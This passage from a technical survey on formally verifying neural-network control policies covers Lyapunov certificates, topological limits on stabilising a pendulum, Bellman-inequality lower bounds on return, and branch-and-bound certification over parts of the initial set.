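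The other neural certificates were two networks that are convex in their input and two ordinary networks. For each, the verifier cut the box into cells, replaced the dynamics in each cell with linear bounds from α,β-CROWN, and used a mixed-integer solver to find the largest possible change in $V$. A negative maximum certifies the cell. Once the original box passed, the verifier added rings around it one at a time until one failed.

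The table gives the mean certified area over five training runs, with a failed run counted as zero.

| Certificate | Pendulum, original box | Pendulum, enlarged box | Path, original box | Path, enlarged box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network, absolute-value term | 50.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
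| Convex network, squared term | 33.6 | 211.5 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary network, absolute-value term | 24.5 | 112.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

The verifier had proved that $V$ decreases everywhere in the original pendulum box outside a small ball, but even the PLNet certified only 23% of the box's area of 576. On path tracking, it certified 38% of a box with an area of 36. When the path-tracking box could grow, the quadratic function certified more than twice as much area as the PLNet, so the extra effort of a neural certificate is not always justified.

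One of the 60 runs failed to certify its original box within the 15-minute limit. The others took between one and six minutes on average, including training. In a separate test with one training run per setting, reducing $\nu$ from 16 to 1 with $\mu$ fixed at 0.5 raised the pendulum's certified area from 232 to 1,511, as the argument about balls would suggest.

These are easy systems. The pendulum's motor is about eight times as strong as gravity, so it can lift the pendulum directly, without first swinging it back and forth to build momentum. The proofs also apply only to a discrete model with steps of 0.05 seconds.

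*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* certifies two systems with three state variables each, the levitated iron ball and the Lorenz system (a standard example of chaos). The policy and the Lyapunov function $V$ each have one hidden layer of 80 neurons. The solver dReal proved that $V$ decreases everywhere in the chosen box except in the central ball. For the iron ball, the box covers air gaps within 1.5 mm of the 7 mm target.

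### When no continuous policy works from every state

Some guarantees are impossible no matter how good the policy and the verifier are. Suppose a continuous policy, such as a ReLU network, should bring a pendulum upright from every starting angle. Continuity means that a small change in the state causes only a small change in torque. Pendulum policies usually receive the sine and cosine of the angle, so a full turn leaves their input unchanged.

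Let $\varphi_t(\theta)$ be the pendulum's angle at time $t$ if it starts at rest at angle $\theta$. At time zero $\varphi_0(\theta) = \theta$, so as $\theta$ goes once around the circle, so does $\varphi_0(\theta)$. The number of times $\varphi_t(\theta)$ goes around as $\theta$ goes around once, counted with direction, is called the winding number, and it is always an integer.

If the policy acts for one control step and the length of that step shrinks gradually to zero, every state ends up where it began. The one-step map therefore deforms continuously into the identity, and so does the map for any number of steps. The winding number is a whole number and cannot change gradually, so it is still 1 at every later time. A loop that winds once around the circle passes through every angle, so at every moment the pendulum is pointing straight down from at least one initial state.

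This start may differ from one moment to the next, but for any time limit, there is a start that leaves the pendulum pointing down when time runs out. No deadline therefore holds for all starts. Nearby starts leave the pendulum almost down, so the counterexamples fill a whole interval of angles. A larger network or a stronger motor would not help.

If the policy keeps the pendulum near upright once it gets there, it also follows that at least one start never settles. Suppose every start settled. Each would do so by some finite time, and nearby starts would settle by the same time. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the circle, so the longest of their times would be a deadline that every start meets, which is impossible.

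Polekhin (2017), in *On topological obstructions to global stabilization of an inverted pendulum*, points to a simpler argument when the torque depends only on the current state. The acceleration of a pendulum at rest is a continuous function of its angle around the circle. If it is positive at some angles and negative at others, it must be zero at two or more, so upright cannot be the only resting place. The hanging pendulum that received no torque was one example of another resting place. On the same pendulum, full torque balances gravity at about 24 degrees from upright, where $\sin\theta = 6/15$. A policy that applies full torque toward upright near this angle lifts the pendulum from a slightly smaller tilt, lets it fall from a slightly larger one, and holds it still forever if it starts at rest at that angle.

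### The published theorems

Polekhin's main theorems concern a pendulum whose pivot accelerates horizontally. A control law sets the acceleration, which may depend on the angle, the angular velocity and the time. The law must be continuous, and locally Lipschitz in the state, which limits how sharply the acceleration can change between nearby states. For every such law, there is an initial state above the horizontal from which the pendulum stays above the horizontal for as long as the motion is defined. If the law also has a target above the horizontal with a local Lyapunov function, there is an initial state from which the pendulum stays above the horizontal and never comes close to the target.

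The proof uses the fact that a horizontal push on the pivot cannot lift a horizontal rod. It takes a curve of starting states that runs from one horizontal position to the other through the target. The rod falls left from states near one end, falls right from states near the other, and settles from some in between. If a state leads to one of these outcomes, nearby states lead to the same outcome. Because the curve is connected, these three separate groups cannot cover it, so the rod must neither fall nor settle from at least one state on it.

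This argument doesn't rely on treating the angle as a point on a circle, so it applies even if the policy treats 0 and 360 degrees as different states. The theorem on settling also allows a motor at the pivot, provided it is too weak to lift the pendulum from rest at the horizontal. A motor that can balance gravity only up to 24 degrees is too weak, so the theorem covers continuous-time control of that pendulum by any ReLU network with a local Lyapunov function. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's motor is too strong for the theorem to apply.

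Polekhin also cites a general theorem that no continuous policy can make all states settle at one point if the system's possible positions form a closed space, meaning one that is bounded and has no edge. The angles of a pendulum and the orientations of a drone both form such spaces. A policy that succeeded would continuously shrink the whole space to a point, which is impossible for a closed space.

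A different obstruction can appear arbitrarily close to the target. Kvalheim (2022), in *Obstructions to Asymptotic Stabilization*, describes a test due to Brockett for systems $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$ in ordinary Euclidean space. If a policy makes a point stable and the resulting motion is continuously differentiable, $f$ must be able to produce every sufficiently small velocity. A standard example that fails is

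$$\dot{x} = u, \qquad \dot{y} = v, \qquad \dot{z} = xv - yu,$$

a simplified model of a vehicle that cannot move sideways. Moving in $z$ alone would require $u = v = 0$, which makes $\dot{z}$ zero too. Suitable manoeuvres can take this system from any state to any other, yet no smooth policy of the current state makes the target stable.

The pendulum passes Brockett's test because its problem comes from the shape of the whole state space, which the test cannot detect. Kvalheim extends such tests to targets that are sets instead of points, but the extended test is also a condition on behaviour near the target. If two closed loops both settle on the same target, it must be possible to deform one motion into the other near the target without any intermediate motion coming to rest outside it.

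### Ways around the obstruction

The obstructions concern settling, so a safety guarantee can still cover every start. A pendulum that hangs still forever violates no speed limit.

A discontinuous policy can also avoid bad starts. A network that scores a fixed list of actions and picks the highest-scoring one is discontinuous, and it can break the tie at the bottom by always pushing right. Noise near the switching point may make such a policy flip between actions, and a verifier must allow for both actions in any box that contains a switching point. A continuous network with a very steep transition still has bad starts, although they may be harder to find.

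A time-varying policy can help with the vehicle but not with the pendulum, where the winding argument still applies. Memory helps only if it introduces a jump. If the memory always starts at the same value and changes continuously, the pendulum's winding number is still 1. A policy can instead decide once which way to swing and store that decision, so that noise cannot keep reversing it.

A count of full turns is another kind of memory. Ledesma Martin and Pauli treat the pendulum's angle as a number that doesn't reset after a full turn, and their original box covers nearly two turns in each direction. Someone who installs the policy must choose the starting count, which introduces a jump at some angle. The count can also make the policy move a pendulum that is already upright. Their largest certified region contains a ball of radius 14, by the formula $\mu d/\nu$ with $d = 28$, so it includes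 an upright pendulum at rest at $2\pi$. The certificate guarantees that the policy will swing this pendulum through a full turn to bring the count back to nearly zero.

The remaining option is to exclude the bad starts. Polekhin shows that they form at least a one-parameter family, so for the pendulum an engineer would have to exclude a strip around a curve of angles and velocities. The strip can be thin. Under full torque, a small error near the balance point at 24 degrees grows by a factor of $e^{3.7}$ every second, so for pendulums that start at rest there, making the excluded interval ten times narrower adds only about 0.6 seconds to the deadline.

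## Lower bounds on the return from every initial state

To certify a policy's performance, a verifier has to prove that its value meets a return threshold, $V_\pi(s_0) \geq c$, for every $s_0$ in the initial set. A proof that a pendulum policy gets the pendulum upright before a deadline isn't enough, because it doesn't show how much reward the policy loses on the way. The verifier rarely needs the exact value of $V_\pi$, since it can use any function that provably lies below $V_\pi$ and has a minimum of at least $c$ over the initial set.

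### Finite problems

A problem with finitely many states needs no approximation. The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, a relationship known as the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s').$$

Here $r(s)$ is the reward for the policy's action in $s$, and $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that this action leads to $s'$. Each state gives one linear equation, and with $\gamma$ below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. The lowest value in that solution is the worst case.

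Suppose a delivery robot is either working or stuck. While working it earns 1 per step and gets stuck with probability 0.1. While stuck it earns nothing and frees itself with probability 0.5. With a discount of 0.9, the equations are

$$V_w = 1 + 0.9\,(0.9V_w + 0.1V_s), \qquad V_s = 0.9\,(0.5V_w + 0.5V_s),$$

which give $V_w \approx 8.59$ and $V_s \approx 7.03$. The expected return is therefore at least 7.03 from either start.

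The same approach works if an engineer knows the probabilities only within ranges, provided each state and action has its own independent range. The average in the Bellman equation then becomes the lowest average that the ranges allow. If the chance of getting stuck could be anything from 0.1 to 0.2, the guaranteed return falls to 6.16.

A guarantee relative to the best possible policy is harder to check. In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) require a policy's expected return to be within a fixed distance of the optimum from every state and under every model in a set. Changing the model changes both the policy's return and the optimum. They prove that finding a violation is NP-hard even for a single policy.

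In one case study, doctors could choose among several treatments for high blood pressure at each visit. The guarantee limits the total loss to 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health), whichever treatments the doctor picks over time. The method certified alternatives for 93.6% of about 32 million adults with more than one admissible treatment. When it ignored uncertainty in future blood pressure and cholesterol, it met the limit for only 0.2%.

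Replacing a continuous problem with a grid makes it finite, but four state variables with 100 values each already give 100 million equations. The solution also covers only the grid points unless there is a bound on how much the value function changes between them.

### Adding the lowest reward in each reachable set

For continuous states, one route builds on reachable sets. Let $\hat S_k$ contain every state that the closed loop can occupy at step $k$, and let $m_k$ be the lowest reward anywhere in $\hat S_k$. Every trajectory earns at least $m_k$ at step $k$, so

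$$V_\pi(s_0) \;\geq\; \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k m_k \qquad \text{for every } s_0 \in S_0.$$

In the running example, the reward is $-x^2$ and the first set is $[-1, 1]$. If a method multiplies the half-width of the set by $q$ at each step, the lowest reward at step $k$ is $-q^{2k}$. The discounted sum of these rewards is then $-1/(1 - 0.9q^2)$, provided $0.9q^2$ is below 1.

| Method | Growth per step, $q$ | $0.9q^2$ | Certified worst return |
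|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sets | 0.5 | 0.225 | −1.29 |
| Quadratic neuron bounds | 0.625 | 0.352 | −1.54 |
| Linear relaxation, $\alpha = 1/2$ | 0.75 | 0.506 | −2.03 |
| Intervals | 1.5 | 2.025 | none |

Linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −2.03 on the return, which is loose but useful. The true worst return is −1.29 and the mean is −0.43. Plain intervals give no finite bound because their squared width grows faster than the discount shrinks it.

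A verifier can compute only finitely many sets, so it also needs a bound on the rewards after the last one. Here, ten steps of linear relaxation show that the state is within 0.056 of zero, and the same relaxation shows that it stays there. The later rewards therefore lower the return by at most 0.011 in total. With only the bound $|x| \le 1$, the verifier would have to allow for a further loss of 3.49.

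Even exact reachable sets can give a loose bound, because the lowest rewards at different steps may belong to different trajectories. Suppose one initial state leads to a loss of 1 at the first step and another leads to a loss of 1 at the second. Neither return is below −1, but the discounted sum of the lowest rewards is −1.9. Bounding the two initial states separately removes the error, and splitting a continuous initial set into pieces reduces it. The running example does not have this error because $x = 1$ gives the lowest reward at every step.

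### The Bellman-inequality certificate

The other route avoids following trajectories. Let $I$ be an invariant set that contains the initial set, and let $W$ be a bounded function on $I$ that satisfies

$$W(s) \;\leq\; r(s) + \gamma\,W(s') \qquad \text{for every } s \in I,$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. Then $W(s) \leq V_\pi(s)$ throughout $I$.

To prove this, apply the inequality at $s_0$, then at $s_1$, and so on. Each application replaces the last $W$ with a reward and a later $W$:

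$$W(s_0) \leq r_0 + \gamma W(s_1) \leq r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 W(s_2) \leq \dots \leq \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^n W(s_n).$$

By invariance, the inequality holds at every state along the trajectory. As $n$ grows, the sum approaches the return. The last term vanishes because $W$ is bounded and $\gamma^n$ tends to zero, which leaves $W(s_0) \leq V_\pi(s_0)$.

In the running example, try $W(x) = -cx^2$. The next state is $0.5x$, so the condition is

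$$-cx^2 \;\leq\; -x^2 - 0.9 \times 0.25\,c\,x^2,$$

which holds exactly when $0.775c \geq 1$, so $c$ must be at least about 1.2903. Choosing $c = 1.3$ proves that the return is at least −1.3 from every start in $[-1, 1]$. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound on the value in the same way. It holds with $c = 1.2$, so the value at $x = 1$ must lie between −1.3 and −1.2.

Without the requirement that $W$ is bounded, the inequality can give a false lower bound. Under the overcorrecting policy $u = -5x$, the next state is $-1.5x$ and the return is minus infinity from every start except zero. But $W(x) = x^2/1.025$ satisfies the inequality everywhere and would imply a positive return from those same starts. The proof fails because $W$ grows faster along the trajectory than the discount shrinks it, so the last term never vanishes. The proof only requires $W$ to be bounded above, so it still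 works for $-cx^2$, which is never positive.

### Allowing for small errors

Over-approximation usually leaves a small gap in the inequality somewhere. Suppose a verifier can prove only that $W(s) \leq r(s) + \gamma W(s') + \eta$ for some small $\eta$. The extra terms in the proof add up to $\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots$, so the value is still at least

$$W(s) - \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

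This makes return bounds easier to check near the target than Lyapunov conditions, which fail there for any positive slack. Suppose a verifier splits $[-1, 1]$ so that only the piece $[-0.05, 0.05]$ contains the kink in the ReLUs. Outside this piece, $W = -1.3x^2$ satisfies the inequality exactly. Inside it, linear relaxation places the next state within 0.0125 of $0.5x$, so the inequality could fail by at most 0.0009. Multiplying by 10 shows that this lowers the return bound by 0.009, so the certified worst return is still about −1.31.

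A natural candidate for $W$ is the critic, a second network that many reinforcement-learning algorithms train to estimate the value. An engineer can bound the critic's error in the Bellman equation by $\eta$ and then subtract $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ from its output. In principle, α,β-CROWN can check the inequality in the same way as the Lyapunov and barrier conditions of Li and colleagues.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a similar argument for networks that estimate which states can reach a given set within a time limit. If the network's error at the deadline $T$ is at most $\epsilon_1$, and the network satisfies the governing equation to within $\epsilon_2$ everywhere, then its estimate at time $t$ is off by at most $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2(T - t)$. This bound grows with the remaining time because there is no discount.

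### Quadratic certificates for linear dynamics

If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, a solver can search directly for a quadratic $W$. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, do this for neural policies. They look for a matrix $P$ such that the discounted cost from every starting state $x_0$ is at most $x_0^\top P x_0$, so the return is at least $-x_0^\top P x_0$. Their proof sums the inequality over time, as the proof above does.

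To make the search tractable, the method replaces each neuron with a quadratic inequality. A ReLU's output $y$ lies between zero and its input $z$, so $y(z - y) \geq 0$. The solver then searches for a $P$ that works for every output these inequalities allow. Finding $P$ is a convex problem that standard software solves reliably, and the resulting bound holds for every initial state.

The replacement can lose a lot of information. In the running example, the inequalities allow both neurons to output zero in every state. The policy would then do nothing, and staying at $x$ forever gives a return of $-x^2/(1 - 0.9) = -10x^2$. The best certificate is therefore $-10x^2$. At $x = 1$, this is no better than assuming the lowest possible reward in $[-1, 1]$ at every step. Rewriting the policy as $u = -x$, without neurons, gives the exact answer, but a trained network rarely has such a simple form.

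Calafiore and El Ghaoui also study a system that is unstable without control, $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$, with $u$ limited to between −1 and 1. For starts in $[-1, 1]$, the best linear policy is $u = -x$. It halves the state at every step, so with the same discount its returns match the running example. A policy made from two ReLUs can push harder near zero:

$$u = \begin{cases} -1.5x & \text{if } |x| \leq 2/3, \\ -1 \text{ or } 1, \text{ towards zero} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

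The state reaches zero within two steps, which improves the mean return from −0.43 to −0.36 and the worst from −1.29 to −1.225. If the state starts beyond 2, even the strongest allowed push is too weak to stop it from growing, so no policy can achieve a finite return. Any return certificate for this system must therefore begin with an invariant set.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certifies another measure of performance, the $\ell_2$ gain, which limits the total squared error a disturbance can cause relative to the disturbance's own total squared size. The method uses bisection to find the largest sublevel set on which α,β-CROWN can verify the required inequality.

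### Acting greedily on a value estimate

Some policies consist of nothing but a value estimate $\hat V$. They act greedily, which means choosing the action that maximises $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$. A classical result bounds their loss from every state. If $\hat V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value $V^*$ everywhere, the greedy policy satisfies

$$V^*(s) - V_\pi(s) \;\leq\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \qquad \text{for every } s.$$

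For the proof, suppose the greedy action earns $r$ and leads to $s'$, while the optimal action earns $r^*$ and leads to $s^*$. The greedy action scores at least as high under $\hat V$. Replacing $\hat V$ with $V^*$ changes each score by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so

$$r + \gamma V^*(s') \;\geq\; r^* + \gamma V^*(s^*) - 2\gamma\varepsilon \;=\; V^*(s) - 2\gamma\varepsilon.$$

Since $V_\pi(s) = r + \gamma V_\pi(s')$, the shortfall $\delta(s) = V^*(s) - V_\pi(s)$ is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta(s')$. Applying this inequality repeatedly gives the bound $2\gamma\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$.

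The result covers all states, but it is weak when the discount is close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss can be up to $198\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so an error of 0.51 in the estimate leaves no guarantee. Limiting the loss to 10 would require an estimate accurate to about 0.05 in every state.

The formula itself cannot be tightened. Suppose a policy can stop, which gives a reward of 0 from then on, or continue, which gives a reward of −0.99 and leaves it in the same state. Stopping is optimal, so the running and stopped states both have an optimal value of 0. Let their estimated values be 0.5 and −0.5, respectively. Continuing then scores $-0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = -0.495$, and stopping scores $0.99 \times (-0.5) = -0.495$. If the policy breaks the tie by continuing, it continues forever and its return is 99 below optimal, which is exactly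 $198 \times 0.5$.

In practice $V^*$ is unknown, so a verifier has to bound $\varepsilon$ using a quantity it can check. The usual choice is $\eta$, the largest error in the optimal Bellman equation, $\hat V(s) = \max_a [r + \gamma \hat V(s')]$, because $\varepsilon \leq \eta/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting this into the greedy bound limits the loss to $19{,}800\eta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The Bellman-inequality certificate gives a much tighter bound from the same information. The greedy action attains the maximum, so $\hat V$ satisfies the Bellman inequality for the greedy policy to within $\eta$. The policy's value is therefore at least $\hat V - 100\eta$. The optimal value is at most $\hat V + 100\eta$, so the loss is at most $200\eta$.

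### CAROL

Certified return bounds for deep policies grew out of work on adversarial attacks, in which someone tampers with the policy's sensor readings. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) mentions two earlier certificates for cumulative reward, one of which added random noise to the readings. The paper's method, CAROL, works with continuous actions and bounds the return from below by summing the lowest rewards in reachable sets.

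The adversary may shift each reading of the state by a small amount, but cannot change the state itself. In one example, the state $s$ starts at 1, and the policy outputs an action $a$ equal to its reading of $s$. The reward is $s + a$, and the next state is $s + a$ plus noise that averages zero. The adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.5. The first action is therefore between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and, apart from noise, the next state are both at least 1.5. The second reading is then at least 1, which makes the second reward at least 2.5. The expected total over the two steps is at least 4, compared with 6 without an attack. An adversary that always subtracts 0.5 brings the expected total to exactly 4, so the bound is tight.

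CAROL cannot access the true dynamics, so it learns a network model of them while training the policy. It widens each reachable set by a measured bound on the model's error, which held with 90% probability at each step in the experiments. Training penalises the gap between the ordinary reward and the certified one.

CAROL's certificate covers every allowed attack but not every initial state, because CAROL samples initial states, bounds the return from each one, and averages the results. To cover every initial state, it would have to begin from the whole initial set, which would make the set of states at each later step wider.

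The certificate is also only probabilistic. Yang and colleagues prove that the true return is at least the computed average minus two corrections. The first shrinks as the number of samples grows, and the second is a constant multiplied by $1 - (1-\delta)^T$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the model's error exceeds its limit at a given step and $T$ is the horizon. With $\delta = 0.1$, this factor is 0.65 after 10 steps.

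CAROL was tested on four simulated robots. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes for CAROL and MBPO, the standard algorithm it builds on. The attacks shifted readings by up to 0.05 or 0.075, depending on the robot.

| Robot | MBPO, no attack | MBPO, attacked | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 | 2,874 | 3,290 | 3,201 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,617 | 3,784 | 3,774 |
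| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 2,315 | 5,822 | 3,962 |
| Ant | 4,052 | 406 | 5,697 | 5,362 |

These observed returns are much better than what CAROL could certify. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, but the certified return was already poor at 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah. The main certificates were also computed for shifts of only 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller than the attacks in the table. In example runs from the same initial state, the certified return stayed below the return under attack, and the gap widened with the horizon. Loose certification may not explain the whole gap, since a stronger attack could lower the observed return.

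### Reward martingales

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, took the other route and proved a bound for each initial state. The noise in their readings is random with a known distribution, and the dynamics are known and deterministic. A reward martingale is a function $h$ that satisfies a version of the Bellman inequality. For a lower bound, every state before the end of the episode must satisfy

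$$h(s) \;\leq\; r(s) + \mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big].$$

If $h$ is at most $K'$ in the final states, the expected total reward from $s_0$ is at least $h(s_0) - K'$.

Because there is no discount here, the proof needs another way to control the last term. Zhi and colleagues assume that the expected episode length is finite and that $h$ changes by a bounded amount per step. The result is false without the first condition, since a policy that loops forever and earns nothing satisfies the inequality with $h = 100$ but has a return of zero.

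They train $h$ as a neural network and check it on a grid. To cover the states between grid points, they add a margin based on how fast the policy, the dynamics and $h$ can change. If a point fails, they add it to the training data and repeat the process with a finer grid. The check replaces the reward in each state with the lowest reward in any state. This doesn't loosen the bound in CartPole, where every step earns the same reward, but it could make the bound very loose in a task with an occasional large penalty.

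The tests covered CartPole, MountainCar and two small control benchmarks, with two to four state variables and policies of up to 600 neurons. Finding a lower bound took 11 to 38 minutes on CartPole and one of the control benchmarks. The certified bounds closely enclosed the average return over 200 simulated episodes from each start. This is partly because training pushed the lower bound towards a target just below the worst simulated return, but the bound is valid because of the grid check, not the simulations.

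### Bounds that account for risk

An expected return can hide rare disasters even when it covers every start. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a measure that penalises variation in the return $G$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[G], \qquad \beta < 0.$$

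The policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its readings. This limits the effect of an attack, because the distributions of the noisy readings with and without the attack overlap. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For an attack of total size $\epsilon$, this distance is at most $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\epsilon = \sigma$, the bound is about 0.38, so if returns lie between 0 and 100, an attack could lower the expected return by at most about 38.

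The method needs only simulated episodes, not a model that a verifier can analyse, but each bound covers only one initial state and holds with 99% confidence. The derivation assumes that the adversary alters only the first reading. On Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-replacement problem, training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, but too much made the policy overcautious and lowered the bound.

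### Return bounds and safety proofs

A policy can meet a lower bound on return and still act unsafely, if the unsafe act is rare or late enough. Suppose a successful episode earns 100 and a crash earns 0. A policy proven to have an expected return of at least 99 from every start could still crash in one of every hundred episodes.

Discounting also hides late failures, as with the policy that let $x$ jump to 1.9 at step ten. In the running example, rewards are never positive, and leaving $[-1, 1]$ at step $t$ lowers the return by more than $0.9^t$. The certificate $W = -1.3x^2$ guarantees a return of at least −0.325 from $x = 0.5$. Since $0.9^{10}$ is about 0.35, this bound by itself rules out leaving the interval during the first ten steps, but not at step 11. Making the penalty ten times larger would rule out leaving for only about 22 more steps.

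Proving the threshold for every state in an invariant set rules out the late failures. A trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it, so the bound also applies from every later state, including any where a violation would occur. If no reward is positive and every unsafe state has a reward below −1.3, a return of at least −1.3 from every state in the set means that the set contains no unsafe state. The trajectory is therefore safe for all time. This works only if the reward penalises everything that counts as unsafe.

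A safety proof implies only a weak lower bound on the return. If a policy keeps $|x|$ within 1, the reward is at least −1 at every step and the return is at least −10. The policy that always outputs zero is safe but useless. It earns exactly −10 from $x = 1$, nearly eight times the loss of the running policy, and would fail a specification that requires both safety and a return of at least −1.3.

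## Certifying part of the initial set

Many policies meet a specification from most starting states but not all. The policy in the running example earns a return of at least −1 from about 88% of $[-1, 1]$. A verifier that checks the whole interval at once finds a counterexample at $x = 1$ and stops. If it instead divides the interval and checks each part separately, it can certify nearly all of that 88%.

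### Dividing the set into cells

The usual procedure is branch and bound over cells of the initial set. The verifier tries to prove the specification for every start in a cell, searches the cell for a counterexample if the proof fails, and splits it if neither succeeds. It continues until no undecided cell remains, the cells reach a minimum size, or time runs out, whereas a verifier that needs only a single answer would stop at the first counterexample. Each cell ends up proved, refuted or undecided, and the proved cells together form the verified region.

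One counterexample refutes the specification for a whole cell, but other starts in that cell may satisfy it. To find them, a verifier can split refuted cells too, until it can prove that every start in a piece fails. The table shows the result for a return of at least −1 in the running example. It lists only positive starts because negative ones mirror them. With a cut at zero, linear relaxation is exact, so the returns at the two ends of a cell bound all the returns inside it.

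| Cell | Lowest return | Highest return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.32 | 0 | proved |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.73 | −0.32 | proved |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | −0.99 | −0.73 | proved |
| 0.875 to 0.9375 | −1.13 | −0.99 | some starts fail |
| 0.9375 to 1 | −1.29 | −1.13 | every start fails |

The verified region is $|x| \leq 0.875$, or 87.5% of the interval. Each further split halves the cell containing the true boundary, but a cell containing the boundary always remains.

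An undecided cell may still be safe. The policy in the running example earns at least −1.5 from every start, but linear relaxation with $\alpha = 1/2$ over the whole interval certifies a lower bound of only −2.03. The cell $[-1, 1]$ is therefore undecided for the threshold −1.5 until the verifier splits it at zero.

Every start in a proved cell has the same guarantee it would have if the whole initial set had been proved. The guarantee still holds if the trajectory later enters an undecided cell. For example, if the proof covers 50 steps and the trajectory enters an undecided cell at step 40, the remaining ten steps are still safe.

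### Volume and probability

Suppose a verifier proves a specification on 95% of the volume of the initial set. If every start is equally likely, the policy satisfies the specification with a probability of at least 95%, and possibly more, since some unproved starts may also be fine. With any other distribution, the 95% says nothing about probability. In the running example, if half of all starts have $|x|$ above 0.9, at most half of them carry a guarantee, although the verified region covers 87.5% of the interval. The correct lower bound adds up the probability of starting in each proved cell:

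$$P(\text{specification holds}) \;\geq\; \sum_{\text{proved cells } C} p_0(C).$$

The volume also depends on which variables an engineer uses to describe the state. If a car can start at any speed up to 40 m/s, a proof for speeds up to 20 m/s covers half the range of speeds but only a quarter of the range of kinetic energies.

With many state variables, a proof that covers a small share of the initial set's volume can still cover most starts. For example, a proof for the middle 90% of the range of each of 12 variables covers only $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of the volume, but it may cover nearly all starts if most of them lie near the middle.

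### Starts that no policy can save

Some starts lead to failure whatever the policy does. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25 \text{ m}$$

to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts 20 m from a wall and has no room to steer around it, it will hit the wall at about 9 m/s even under full braking. Retraining the policy cannot remove this counterexample, so the engineer should exclude the start from the initial set and make sure by other means, such as a speed limit, that the car never begins there.

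These starts can make up a large share of the initial set. If the speed ranges from 0 to 20 m/s and the gap from 0 to 50 m, one sixth of the combinations leave too little room to brake, so no policy can be proved safe on more than 83% of the set. A proof that covers 75% of the set is therefore a good result, because it includes 90% of the starts from which any policy could avoid a collision.

For most systems there is no formula for the hopeless starts, but a verifier can compute bounds on them. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, do this for tasks in which a system must reach a target without failing first. Let $l(x)$ be positive outside the failure set and $r(x)$ be positive inside the target. They define a value that satisfies

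$$V(x) = \max_u \min\big\{\, l(x),\; \max\{\, r(x),\; \gamma V(f(x,u)) \,\} \big\},$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the next state. This value is positive exactly when some policy succeeds from $x$. The system must not be failing now, and it must either be in the target already or be able to move to another state with a positive value.

The method divides the state space into cells and bounds $V$ in each one. For every action, it simulates one step from the centre of the cell, then draws a box around the result large enough to contain the successors of every state in the cell. It computes the lower bound on $V$ as if the next state lands in the worst cell this box touches, and the upper bound as if it lands in the best. If the lower bound is positive, some policy succeeds from every state in the cell. If the upper bound is zero or less, no policy succeeds from any of them, provided the system has finitely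 many actions and the calculation includes them all. The method splits the cells that neither bound settles along their longest side and repeats the calculation.

The lower bound also gives a deadline. If $r$ is at most 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.96, a lower bound of 0.1 means that the system can reach the target within 39 steps, because $0.5 \times 0.96^{40}$ is below 0.1.

In one test, a car moved at constant speed and could only go straight or turn left or right at a fixed rate. It had to reach a target without touching a round obstacle or leaving a square area. Tabbara and colleagues used 1.728 million cells and proved that some policy succeeds from 57% of them and that no policy succeeds from another 27%. The obstacle fills only about 15% of the state space, so in many of the states where every policy fails, the car has not yet hit anything but can no longer turn in time.

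For a fixed policy, the same calculation without the maximum over actions finds the initial states that this policy can handle. The verifier must also bound the network's actions over each cell. Comparing the two results separates failures caused by the policy from those that no policy could avoid.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

A verifier can also start from the unsafe set and compute which states lead into it. For example, the overcorrecting policy $u = -5x$ sends $x$ to $-1.5x$. If the unsafe set is $|x| > 1$, states with $|x| > 2/3$ become unsafe within one step, those with $|x| > 4/9$ within two steps, and those with $|x| > (2/3)^k$ within $k$ steps. The safe initial states for a horizon of five steps are therefore those with $|x|$ up to 0.13. This set shrinks to the point zero as the horizon grows.

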